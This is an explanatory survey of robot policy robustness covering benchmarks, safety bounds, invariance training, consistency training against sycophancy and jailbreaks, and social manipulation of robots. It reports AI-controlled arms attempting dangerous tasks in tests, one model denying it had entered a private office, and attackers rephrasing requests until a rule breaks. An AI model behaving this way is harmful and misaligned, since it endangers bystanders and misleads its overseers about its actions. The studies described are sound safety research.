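Each case was run twice with the same task, starting state and random seed. The first run had no changes. The second replayed the first run's actions exactly until the gripper came near the object, then one thing was changed and the policy continued from there. Because the two runs are identical up to that moment, any difference in outcome comes from the change and not from earlier luck. Each policy had 8,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each of eight changes.

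Every policy did worse after the change, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. These averages understate the disruption because a few runs succeeded only after the change. MolmoAct2, for example, solved 6,427 cases when nothing changed. With the change, it lost 1,336 of those and gained 264 others. Its success rate fell by only 13.4 points, from 80.3% to 66.9%, but it failed in 20.8% of the cases it had solved before. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in points, mainly because it solved only 26.1% of cases to begin with, but it lost 56.1% of the cases it had solved.

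| What changed | Fall in success rate across the 14 policies (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Position of the target or its destination | 21.2 to 52.4 |
| Camera position or sensor noise | 13.3 to 49.7 |
| Lighting, visual theme or extra objects | 1.2 to 16.2 |
| An obstacle in the path | 1.8 to 8.3 |

Some of the drops in performance are extreme. The policy Fast-WAM went from 43.4% to 0.3% when noise appeared in its camera images. The drops might partly occur because many policies choose several actions at once and carry them all out before getting a new observation, so they briefly act on outdated information. On 800 of the pairs, Zhang and colleagues varied how often the policies got new observations. This affected performance, but at every setting the policies did worse with a change than without one.

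The paired design resembles the two-run comparison needed for relational invariance, except that some of these changes should affect the robot's behaviour. For example, the robot should reach to a new place when the mug moves, but not when the lights dim.

LIBERO-MAX scores task completion, so it measures the rows of the two-by-two table but not the columns. Obstacles reduced scores the least, but a policy that knocked an obstacle aside could score as well as one that went around it, and in a kitchen the obstacle may be a person's forearm.

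### Guarantees for kitchens nobody has tested

The strongest guarantee is a worst-case bound over a stated set of environments. Suppose a robot carrying a kettle at 0.8 m/s can brake at 2 m/s² on a dry floor but only 0.5 m/s² on a wet one. It needs 16 cm to stop on the dry floor and 64 cm on the wet one. If it always allows 64 cm, it can stop in time on any floor with at least as much grip as the wet one, however often the floor is wet. On dry floors, this is four times the distance it needs. The guarantee does not cover spilled oil, which may offer less grip.

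Worst-case bounds require somebody to know the limits of the set. Majumdar and colleagues' work on PAC-Bayes control instead assumes that the training environments and the future ones come at random from the same distribution, which may be unknown. The robot's training produces a probability distribution $P$ over policies, from which the robot picks one at random. If each environment has a cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training environments,

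$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \;\le\; C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $C_{\text{new}}$ is the expected cost in new environments and $C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost in training. The developer fixes $P_0$, a distribution over policies, before seeing the training environments, and KL measures how far training has moved $P$ from $P_0$. The bound is therefore looser when training has fitted the policy closely to the training kitchens.

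Let the cost be 1 if the robot splashes someone and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 simulated kitchens, a 2% splash rate in training, a KL term of 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is about 0.097, so the splash rate in new kitchens is at most about 12%. This guarantee covers kitchens the robot has never entered, but only on average, so it does not rule out a splash in any particular kitchen. It also does not extend to a different kind of kitchen.

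Conformal prediction is a third method, which bounds an error on the next run. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, apply it to the largest error in a run between how a model predicts the robot will move and how it actually moves. An engineer records this error in $n$ calibration runs, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes number

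$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

as the bound. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest error. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 ranks among the whole group. The probability that it stays within the bound is therefore at least 95%. The engineer does not need to know the shape of the distribution or how the model works.

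### How a small shift doubles the failures

The 95% figure depends on calibration and use having the same distribution. Total variation measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Let $A$ be the event that the error $s$ stays within the bound $q$. If calibration runs come from $P$, runs in use come from $Q$, and the total variation between them is at most 0.05, then

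$$Q(s \le q) \;\ge\; P(s \le q) - 0.05 \;\ge\; 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$$

Coverage can fall this far. Suppose 95 of 100 typical runs stay within the bound. Grandchildren then come to stay, and in five of those 95 runs a child now bumps the arm and the error exceeds the bound. Changing 5% of the runs has doubled the failures from five to ten.

An engineer who expects a shift can calibrate more strictly. To keep 95% coverage in use under a shift of at most 0.02, the engineer can calibrate the bound to 97%. A shift of 0.05 would require a bound with 100% coverage, which no finite sample can provide without a further assumption about how large the error can get.

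The size of the shift is also hard to know. A new camera with slightly different noise could make every image distinguishable from the old ones, so the total variation between the two sets of images would be close to 1. The bound would then be too loose to be useful, even if the robot's errors had hardly changed. Only the shift in the errors matters, and it can't be larger than the shift in the complete runs that produce them. But the engineer needs runs under the new conditions to measure the shift in the errors.

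### Adapting to a slippery floor

A robot that could estimate the floor's grip as it drove would not need to assume the worst case everywhere. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this in environments with a hidden parameter, such as friction or gravity, that the robot cannot sense directly and that can change between episodes.

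Before deployment, their method trains a set of basis functions $g_1, \dots, g_k$, which act as building blocks for predicting motion. During use, the robot predicts its next state as

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t, a_t)$$

and chooses the coefficients $b_i$ that best fit the movements it has just made. This is an ordinary least-squares calculation, so the robot can repeat it as it moves without retraining the network.

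For example, suppose a single basis function predicts that full braking will slow the robot by 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second, as on a dry floor. On a wet floor the robot slows by only 0.05 m/s, so the best coefficient is 0.25. At 0.8 m/s, the predicted stopping distance rises from 16 cm to 64 cm. The robot can then keep the longer distance only on wet floors.

The policy also receives the coefficients as an extra input. A "shield" then samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and filters out those predicted to come too close to an unsafe state. It sets the required margin by adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the bound as new errors arrive. During training, an extra term in the objective discourages actions that lead to high costs.

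In simulated tests, the method gave a better trade-off between reward and safety than the alternatives, including when hidden parameters fell outside the training range. It added little computing time. Kwon and colleagues also prove a link between the shield's prediction errors and the long-run average cost per step, which they want to keep below a set limit. A limit on average cost still allows violations, so it is not an invariant.

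The robot also can't adapt to a change until the change affects its movements. If it has not braked since driving onto the wet patch, its recent movements may contain no sign that braking is now less effective. The basis functions must be able to represent the new dynamics, too. A combination of functions trained on different levels of friction may describe a wet floor well but a loose rug badly. For these reasons, adaptation works best when the robot starts with a cautious assumption about grip and relaxes it only after getting evidence that the grip is good.

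### A safety margin that changes its own data

Kwon and colleagues' margin responds to errors as they occur. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that adaptive conformal prediction generally gives no probabilistic guarantees for control, and they try to recover such a guarantee for one source of shift, the policy itself.

One approach starts with a barrier inequality that has an extra margin $r$ for errors in the model of the robot's motion. If the error never exceeds $r$ during a run, the robot stays in its safe set. But changing $r$ in the filter changes the robot's commands, and different commands can produce larger errors. A 95% conformal bound computed from calibration runs may therefore no longer hold once it is used as $r$, because the robot no longer follows the policy it used in those runs.

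One of their examples shows how badly this can go. A system has a single state variable $x$ and is safe when $x \ge 0$. The engineer's model and the true dynamics are

$$\text{model: } \dot x = u \qquad\qquad \text{truth: } \dot x = -(1+x)\,u$$

where $u$ is the command. The model has the direction wrong. During calibration, the policy always commands $u = -1$, so $x$ rises and every run is safe. If runs start evenly spread between 0 and 1 and last one second, the 95% bound on the model error is about 6.3.

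Now the engineer puts $r = 6.3$ into the filter. With a decay rate of 2, the barrier inequality becomes

$$u \ge 6.3 - 2x$$

According to the model, this large positive command moves $x$ away from the boundary. In reality, it drives $x$ down at a rate of at least 6.3 per second, and every run becomes unsafe within about 0.16 seconds. The calibration was correct and all its runs were safe, but the new commands make the model error about twice the bound.

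This system needs a better model, because a larger margin would not help. At the boundary, the filter requires a command of at least $r$, and the error there is twice the command, so the error exceeds whatever positive margin the engineer chooses.

In more tractable cases, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues update the policy in limited steps. If a policy change can increase the error of any run by at most a budget $M$, then the old bound plus $M$ is valid for the new policy. But $M$ depends on how much the policy changes, which in turn depends on the new margin. To find a margin that satisfies both conditions, they analyse how sensitive the robot's path is to its commands. The robot then collects new runs with the updated policy, and the process repeats.

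They report that the safety guarantee carries over from one update to the next, and demonstrate the method on three case studies. The guarantee is that a run of fixed length stays in the safe set with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. It requires a valid barrier function for the chosen margin and a policy whose commands vary continuously with the state. The true dynamics must be deterministic and unchanging, and the starting states must always come from the same distribution. The method therefore handles a shift caused by the robot's own update, but not one caused by a newly wet floor or visiting grandchildren.

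### When two scenes look the same

Every guarantee so far also depends on the robot sensing the relevant facts. If it can't, there is a limit on what any policy can achieve, however well developers have trained it. The argument has three premises:

1. The robot chooses its action using only its readings so far, including what people have said to it, and perhaps some randomness.
2. Two situations produce exactly the same readings.
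3. No action is safe in both situations.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot, given these readings, takes an action that is safe in the first situation. Every action that is safe in the first situation is unsafe in the second, by the third premise, so the robot fails with probability $1 - p$ in the first and at least $p$ in the second. These probabilities add up to at least 1, so the robot fails at least half the time in one of the two situations.

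For example, a full kettle is slipping out of the gripper, and steam hides whether somebody's hand is just to the left of it or just to the right. The arm has time to swing one way before the kettle falls, and letting it fall on the spot would scald the hand in either case. A policy that always swings right is safe if the hand is on the left but scalds the hand if it is on the right. Choosing a direction at random fails half the time in both cases.

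If the hand is on the left in 99 kitchens out of 100, a robot that always swings right fails in only 1% of them, so an average failure rate can hide the problem here too.

The argument does not require identical readings. If the total variation distance between the readings in the two situations is $\eta$, the two failure probabilities add up to at least $1 - \eta$, so the larger is at least $(1 - \eta)/2$. With $\eta = 0.2$, the robot fails at least 40% of the time in one of the situations.

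The problem disappears if one action is safe in both situations. If the robot has a firm grip and sees steam, it can hold the kettle upright and wait, which is safe wherever the hand is. This is a good reason to design robots so that stopping stays safe for as long as possible, for example by having them carry kettles low and slowly. But stopping is not always a safe option, as in the case of the slipping kettle, and a robot that stops whenever it is in doubt will complete few tasks.

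The robot can also try to make the second premise false by looking again. In one run reported in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, GPT-6 Astra had only the right wrist camera's view and could not see the corkscrew it was supposed to grasp. It moved the right arm to search, then kept that arm's camera on the scene while it grasped with the left hand. The extra movements turned an ambiguous view into a usable one.

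### Sight and judgement in Robocurve's test

A robot can also harm someone when it sees clearly. An experiment from November 2026 by Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots, gives some evidence about both kinds of failure. According to the news site Arab 48, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google controlled two arms using three low-resolution cameras. The five tasks were all dangerous, such as stabbing a baby doll or pouring water into a toaster. In 900 trials, each model tried each task 12 times with clear images, 12 with blurred images, and 12 with images that the researchers had altered to make the dangerous objects look harmless.

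ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the counts:

| Camera images | Trials | Unsafe attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 300 | 263 | 88% |
| Altered | 300 | 291 | 97% |

The dangerous objects were in plain view in the clear images, so most of the 81 attempts were probably errors in judgement, though some may have been errors in perception because the cameras had low resolution.

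The altered images are the clearest case of failed perception. If a disguised doll looks exactly like a piece of fruit, a request to cut it looks harmless, and agreeing is a reasonable response to the image. The sensing argument describes a similar situation. Refusing is safe whether or not the fruit is real, but a robot that refused for this reason would have to refuse every request to cut fruit.

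When an image is blurred, the model cannot identify the object, which is a failure of sight, but it may well be able to tell that the picture is blurred. It could then stop, move a camera closer or ask. Trying the task anyway, as it did in 88% of trials, is therefore partly a failure of judgement, and this result ought to worry developers most. Steam and greasy fingerprints can cause blur without an attacker.

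The increase from 27% to 88% is far too large to be chance, but the 27% is not a stable estimate of how models behave with clear images. Robocurve ran a different set of dangerous tasks in September. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, whose title refers to that test, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials outside the doll task. Sun and colleagues likewise saw few refusals when models controlled a physical gripper. The November models may have done better because they used their highest reasoning settings. Arab 48 implies that they also had instructions against harmful tasks, which may also have helped. The choice of tasks may matter too, since in September Fable 5.1 refused the doll task in all 20 trials and refused none of its 80 other trials.

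Robocurve also has a commercial interest in the subject. On the start-up investor Y Combinator's page *Robocurve*, the founders invite developers to have their models and robots evaluated, and alarming results help create demand for that service. But the company is a public benefit corporation with open-source tools, and it published the logs and video of all 300 September trials, so others can check how it scored those trials.

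The Anthropic paper *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) also separates the two kinds of failure, this time in simulation. It reports tests of five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of the situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another situation, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations although it knew or suspected that it had, so poor sight cannot explain the denial. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in a real home.

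The distinction affects what a developer should fix. A sharper camera can help with a blurred doll, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.6 from shooting a protester it could see. If an object is disguised, a sharper camera and better judgement won't be enough if both rely on the altered image. The robot also needs a reading that the disguise doesn't affect, such as the object's weight in the gripper or the view from a separate camera.

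## Training a policy to ignore what should not matter

A robot can see a scene clearly and still rely on the wrong part of it. Suppose the kitchen robot has to judge how hot a mug is before handing it to someone. It can use the temperature of the water it poured in or the steam above the mug. Both clues work well in a cold kitchen. In a warm, dry one, a scalding mug may give off no visible steam, and a robot that had learned to rely on steam would treat the mug as cool. Developers would like to train the robot to ignore steam, ideally without listing every misleading clue in advance.

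### Why causes are safer clues than effects

Hot water heats the mug, and the hot mug produces the steam. The first relation is much the same in every kitchen, but the second also depends on the air. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose a training method based on this difference. They assume that a relation which stays the same across several training environments is more likely to hold in a new one. (This is the statistical sense of invariance.)

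"Invariant Risk Minimization" opens with the example of a program that labels pictures of cows and camels. If most of the cows stand on grass, the program may learn to label any green landscape as a cow. But if 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's, the link between cows and grass varies while the shape of a cow stays the same. Developers usually shuffle their data together, which discards information about which relations vary.

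A small numerical example from the same paper fits the mug. Let $X_1$ be the water's temperature, $Y$ the mug's temperature and $X_2$ the amount of steam, each measured as a difference from its usual value:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \varepsilon_3$$

The three $\varepsilon$ terms are independent random noise. The first two have variance $\sigma^2$, which differs between kitchens, and the third has variance 1. The best linear estimates of $Y$ are:

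| Kitchen | Using water only | Using steam only | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma^2 = 10$ | $X_1$ | $0.95\,X_2$ | $0.09\,X_1 + 0.91\,X_2$ |
| $\sigma^2 = 20$ | $X_1$ | $0.98\,X_2$ | $0.05\,X_1 + 0.95\,X_2$ |

Only the water estimate is the same in both kitchens. Using both clues gives the smallest error in training, so ordinary training produces a formula that combines them but relies mostly on steam. If a fan keeps the steam at its usual level while the water is 10 degrees hotter than usual, the first kitchen's combined formula estimates that the mug is only 0.9 degrees hotter.

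Training the policy to minimise its error in whichever kitchen is worse does not solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, this amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training errors, and minimising any such average still favours a policy that relies on steam.

### The objective of invariant risk minimisation

Let $\Phi$ be a function that turns the robot's inputs into features, and $w$ a predictor that uses those features. Let $R^e$ be the average error in environment $e$. Invariant risk minimisation solves

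$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

The features must allow the same predictor to be the best possible one in every training environment. Among the options that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the lowest total error. In the mug example, water temperature meets the condition because its best multiplier is 1 in both kitchens. Steam does not, because its best multiplier changes from 0.95 to 0.98.

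This is hard to compute, since checking each condition means solving another optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the conditions with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. The penalty measures how quickly the error in each environment would change if $w$ moved slightly away from 1. If the robot estimates the mug's temperature as $0.965\,X_2$, a slightly smaller multiplier would reduce the error in the first kitchen and a slightly larger one would reduce it in the second, so the estimate incurs a penalty in both. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

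In simulations with three training environments, the method recovered the true weights of causes and effects more accurately than ordinary training, often by orders of magnitude. The simulated data fitted the method's assumptions fairly closely.

### Red, green and grey keys

Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, adapt the idea to control. They replace the predictor with a policy $\pi$ and the error with the expected reward $J^e$:

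$$\max_{\Phi,\, \pi} \sum_{e} J^e(\pi \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\bar \pi} J^e(\bar \pi \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

The algorithm keeps one policy for each type of training environment, and the robot acts on the average of these policies. It updates each policy in turn to raise the averaged policy's reward in that policy's own type of environment. The aim is to reach a point where changing any one policy, with the others held fixed, cannot raise that reward further. Under mild technical conditions, these points correspond to the invariant policies.

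In the main illustration, a simulated robot on a five-by-five grid must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. It trains on 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green ones, and is then tested on 50 layouts with grey keys. The key's colour should not affect what the robot does. But the simulator encodes red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so a policy that uses the colour number receives a value far outside its training range. The reward for reaching the goal is close to 1 for a fast run and falls with each step.

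| Training method | Red keys | Green keys | Grey keys (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.80 ± 0.12 |
| Invariant Policy Optimization | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.85 ± 0.03 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten training runs. The gain of 0.05 is smaller than the spread of the ordinary runs, so it could be chance. The invariant method's smaller spread is more convincing. Its results were similar each time, whereas with ordinary training some runs performed much better with grey keys than others.

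Sonar and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to open doors with almost no friction in the hinge, then tested it on much stiffer ones. At the highest friction, the robot opened 81.0% of doors after invariant training and 78.2% after ordinary training, and the results varied by more than 12 points between runs. However, it hooked the handle properly in all five invariant runs, while in three of the five ordinary runs it learned to push with the outside of the hook, which is less reliable on a stiff door.

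The clearest gain came in a simpler control problem with 1,000 distracting readings that changed between environments. After training in ten environments, the invariant policy scored 43.2 (lower is better) in a new one, compared with 68.8 for an ordinarily trained policy and 32.1 for an ideal controller. With only two training environments, the invariant policy scored 78.8 and the ordinary one 97.7. None of these experiments measured safety, and Sonar and colleagues leave guarantees for new environments to future work.

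### When is an invariant policy the best one?

A policy that ignores steam loses some information that would be useful in most kitchens. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that invariance is unnecessary if the policy observes everything relevant that differs between environments. The developer can then pool all the data and train as usual. For example, a robot with a reliable thermometer pointed at the mug has little need to be trained to ignore steam.

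If something relevant is hidden, they prove that the best invariant policy has the highest worst-case average reward of any policy, provided that:

- some set of observed features has a stable relation to the reward in every environment
- every hidden variable affects the reward directly
- for every environment, there is another in which the observed features look the same overall but the unstable ones carry no information about the hidden variables

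The last condition means the unreliable clues can become completely useless. If steam were only slightly misleading, a policy that used it might do better than the invariant policy even in the worst kitchen. When only the first condition holds, the guarantee is much weaker: the invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as always taking the same action.

These results concern features the robot should ignore, but it must also respond correctly to changes that matter. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that adapt to a large set of shifts, at least some of which change the best action. They prove that, for almost all tasks of the kind they study, an agent whose expected reward is always close to the best possible must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. For small shortfalls in reward, the error in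 the model grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for choosing good actions after such shifts.

The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. Suppose steam hides the mug, and pouring is worth 1 if no hand is there and −9 if one is. An experimenter places someone at the counter with probability $p$ and tells the robot this probability. If a person at the counter has a hand over the mug with probability $q$, and nobody else could, pouring has an expected value of

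$$(1 - pq) - 9pq = 1 - 10pq$$

The best policy stops pouring once $pq$ exceeds 0.1. If the robot stops at $p = 0.5$, its behaviour implies that $q = 0.2$. With enough such experiments, an observer can work out the whole model.

The theorem does not cover tasks in which the agent's action affects the reward by changing the environment, as it normally does in robotics. It would not cover the kettle example if the person pulled their hand away when the kettle started to move. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", where "mediation" is the technical term for such cases.

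### Camera angle, lighting and clutter on real arms

Most current work on robots uses a more direct method, in which developers choose the changes that should not matter, collect examples of them, and train the policy to treat those examples alike. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) does this for camera angle, lighting and clutter.

Their policy first compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, $z$. If two images show the same state of the scene from different angles or in different light, the training adds the squared distance between their lists to the loss. If the images show different states or belong to different goals, it adds a penalty when the lists are too close:

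$$L_{\text{same}} = \lVert z - z' \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{different}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.5 - \lVert z - z' \rVert^2\big)$$

The first term trains the policy to ignore changes of view. Without the second term, the network could satisfy the first by encoding every image as the same numbers. Two further tasks, estimating how the camera moved between two images and locating the important objects, help the network separate the view from the scene. The robot learns its movements at the same time by imitating human demonstrations.

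The image pairs need no robot movements, so they are easy to collect. Yang and colleagues took 10 views of each of 1,000 frozen moments per task in simulators, and made other synthetic images with a video-game engine. They also filmed 50 real scenes, with about 200 images of each, and recorded 200 human demonstrations per task. The real tasks included putting a pen in a cup, opening a tap and using a kitchen rack. They tested each method 20 times on real arms.

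The full method raised the average success rate across changes in camera angle, lighting and clutter by about 40% over plain imitation. It also did over 18% better than a version that used image-generating models to create the extra views. Those models could rotate a view by about 30 degrees but failed at larger angles.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues took the image pairs from DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations. When the camera moved, the robot's success rate was 0.60 for putting a pen in a cup and 0.70 for putting a book in a container. Both rates were 0.40 higher than when the researchers added the same data by ordinary imitation. The exact rates are uncertain with only twenty trials, but gains this large in both tasks are unlikely to be due to chance. The robot still failed three or four times in ten, and the researchers measured task success, not whether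 the arm stayed clear of people.

With 10 views per scene, increasing variety from 100 scenes to 10,000 raised the success rate under new camera angles from 0.27 to 0.43. Success improved slowly, which suggests that robustness to large changes of view needs a great deal of data. Yang and colleagues did not focus on unfamiliar objects.

Developers also have to know which changes to include in training. Yoneda, Yang and colleagues argue in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment* that this is often impossible, so they let the robot adapt after it reaches the new setting. Their method collects unlabelled images there and adjusts the image network until its outputs have the same overall distribution as in training, without changing the rest of the policy. In simulation, this improved performance under new lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. They also tested the method on a physical robot.

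Two kitchens may differ in ways that should affect the robot. If children stand near the counter far more often in the new home, matching its features to the old home's distribution could make the policy represent some of those scenes as scenes without children. Arjovsky and colleagues object more generally that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

### Keeping the same answer under pressure

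The things a policy should ignore can also be words. A language model may answer a question correctly but change its answer when the user expresses a preference for a wrong one, a tendency called sycophancy. It may also refuse a harmful request but comply when someone wraps the request in fiction. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, treat both as failures of consistency. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.)

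In one version of their method, the model first answers the plain prompt $x$. The developer then adds the irrelevant cue, which gives a longer prompt $x'$, and trains the model to produce its original answer $y$ anyway:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the weights before this training and $\theta$ the weights during it. A second version trains the model's internal activations on the longer prompt to match those on the plain one. Neither version needs anyone to write correct answers, so the training data do not go out of date when the developer's guidelines change.

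As a preliminary test, Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain prompt into a small model while it processed the longer one. This raised the share of questions on which the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. They then trained five models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on answers and training on activations reduced sycophancy about equally. Training on answers did not lower accuracy on ordinary questions, and it reduced jailbreaks more than training on activations did.

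Ignoring such cues would be a form of relational invariance for a robot. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) lists earlier uses of consistency training against sycophancy, jailbreaks and drift in a model's persona, all on language models. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) compares four variants, also on language models. These studies do not show whether the method would work on a robot's movements.

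Consistency training may spread unsafe behaviour, because it copies whatever the model does with the plain request. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that it strengthens existing good behaviour but does not teach any that is new. The models that Sun and colleagues tested often attempted dangerous tasks when asked plainly, with no flattery or fiction. Consistency training would teach such a model to attempt them however the request was phrased. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites a finding that the method can worsen a model's existing misalignment.

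### Too few kitchens, or kitchens too alike

If every training kitchen is equally cold and damp, steam predicts heat equally well in all of them, and no method can identify this relation as the unstable one from the data. Splitting one kitchen's data into random halves doesn't help, because both halves have the same distribution. In *Vision*, a position paper on AI agents, Malarkkan, Wang and Fu (2026) conclude more generally that enforcing a constraint "does not create invariance" and can only stabilise what the data already reveal.

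Arjovsky and colleagues prove that their method works for linear problems if the number of sufficiently different environments grows with the size of the problem. They report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They have no similar proof for non-linear models, which include all neural-network policies.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, find the method much less reliable. They study a classification problem in which some features have a fixed relation to the right answer and $d_e$ others have one that varies between environments. In the linear case, the method finds the ideal predictor if there are more than $d_e$ training environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, it relies partly on the unstable features. If 200 aspects of a kitchen's appearance vary in this way, the developer needs at least 201 suitably different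 kitchens.

In the non-linear case, they prove that a predictor can nearly optimise the penalised objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor during training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one once conditions differ enough. If the unstable relations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero. The method therefore fails unless the training environments roughly cover the range of possible environments, in which case ordinary training also works. More data from the same kitchens would not help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited data from each environment.

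This is a serious objection to using the method as evidence of safety, but invariance training may still be useful. The theorem proves that a bad solution exists, but training may not find it. The results on doors and distracting readings suggest that the method sometimes finds a better one. For a robot, however, most of the work is in covering the range of kitchens well enough to trust the method.

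Visual variety may not be enough. In *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on progressively harder variants of a task. Leading VLAs were among the policies that failed these tests despite seeming to cope with changes such as distracting objects.

### Plastic knives and steel knives

A policy can also learn to ignore too much. Suppose a child asks for the toy knife, and a plastic knife and a steel one of the same shape are on the counter. The robot should ignore evening light but not the difference between the knives. If evening light changes the camera image by 10 units and swapping the knives changes it by only 4, a policy trained to ignore every change of up to 10 units will ignore the swap too. Lowering the limit below 4 would make the policy respond to the swap, but it would then also react to the light.

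In the title of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call this kind of conflict a fundamental trade-off between invariance and sensitivity. If training makes the network produce identical features for both knives, the policy cannot tell them apart, and the robot must either risk giving the child a steel knife or refuse to hand over a toy.

Training on pairs avoids the single threshold because the developer specifies which differences matter. Yang and colleagues' second loss term does this by pushing different states apart. The result depends on the labels. A policy trained to ignore clutter might also ignore a hand reaching for the mug, unless the data include pairs in which a hand changes what the robot should do. The same problem arises with words, since the robot should act on the claim "the mug is cracked" but usually not on "I'm a chef".

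### What a penalty leaves behind

Even with well-chosen pairs, a penalty only makes unwanted behaviour less likely. Let $c$ measure how strongly the policy depends on an irrelevant clue. Suppose a little dependence lowers the training error at a rate $g$, and the training adds a squared penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$L(c) = L_0 - g\,c + \lambda c^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at } c = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

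With $g = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 10$, the remaining dependence is 0.01. Making the penalty ten times heavier reduces it to 0.001, but no finite weight brings it to zero as long as the clue helps at all in training. A very heavy penalty can also make the policy worse at its task. Leftover dependence may partly explain why, even with the invariant method, the reward fell from 0.94 to 0.85 when the coloured keys turned grey.

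A penalty is also an average over the training examples. Suppose a developer compares the robot's movements for 1,000 pairs of instructions that should have the same effect. If the movements match in 999 pairs and differ completely in one, the average difference is only 0.001 of the maximum, and training does little to correct it. This may rarely matter for a user who phrases requests at random, but someone who wants the robot to break a rule can keep trying phrasings until one works, and then use it every time.

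## Social manipulation of robots

Social manipulation is an attempt to make a robot break a rule through what people tell it or show it, without altering its software. For example, someone might keep rephrasing a request until the robot breaks a rule. Robots that work among people have to act on what those people say, so developers can't prevent social manipulation by building robots that ignore speech.

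### Requests, information, manipulation and tampering

Social manipulation works through the policy's inputs, either the instruction or the camera images, so it includes holding a misleading note up to the camera. Tampering changes the policy itself, for example by editing its weights or adding harmful examples to its training data. Access controls and signed software updates protect against tampering, but they don't stop someone from manipulating the robot by talking to it.

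| What people do | Kitchen example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Give a legitimate instruction | The owner asks for tea in the green mug | Change the task and keep its rules |
| Supply true new information | A guest points out that the green mug is cracked | Use another mug |
| Manipulate | Someone claims the water is cool so that the robot will pour it near a hand | Keep its rules |
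| Tamper | Someone replaces the file that holds the policy's weights | Nothing it can be relied on to do, since its policy has changed |

The definition depends on the speaker's intent, which the robot cannot observe. A guest who wrongly believes that the water is cool may use the same words as someone who wants to see an accident, and the scald is the same in both cases. The rule about pouring should therefore hold whatever the speaker intends. Intent matters more to the robot's testers, who have to allow for a manipulator's repeated attempts.

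Checking whether a statement is true doesn't show whether it is manipulative either. Someone may truthfully say "I own this robot" to get it to pour hot water over a visitor's hand. Ownership is relevant to who may choose the mug, but it doesn't reduce the risk of burning the visitor.

### The robot at the edge of a table

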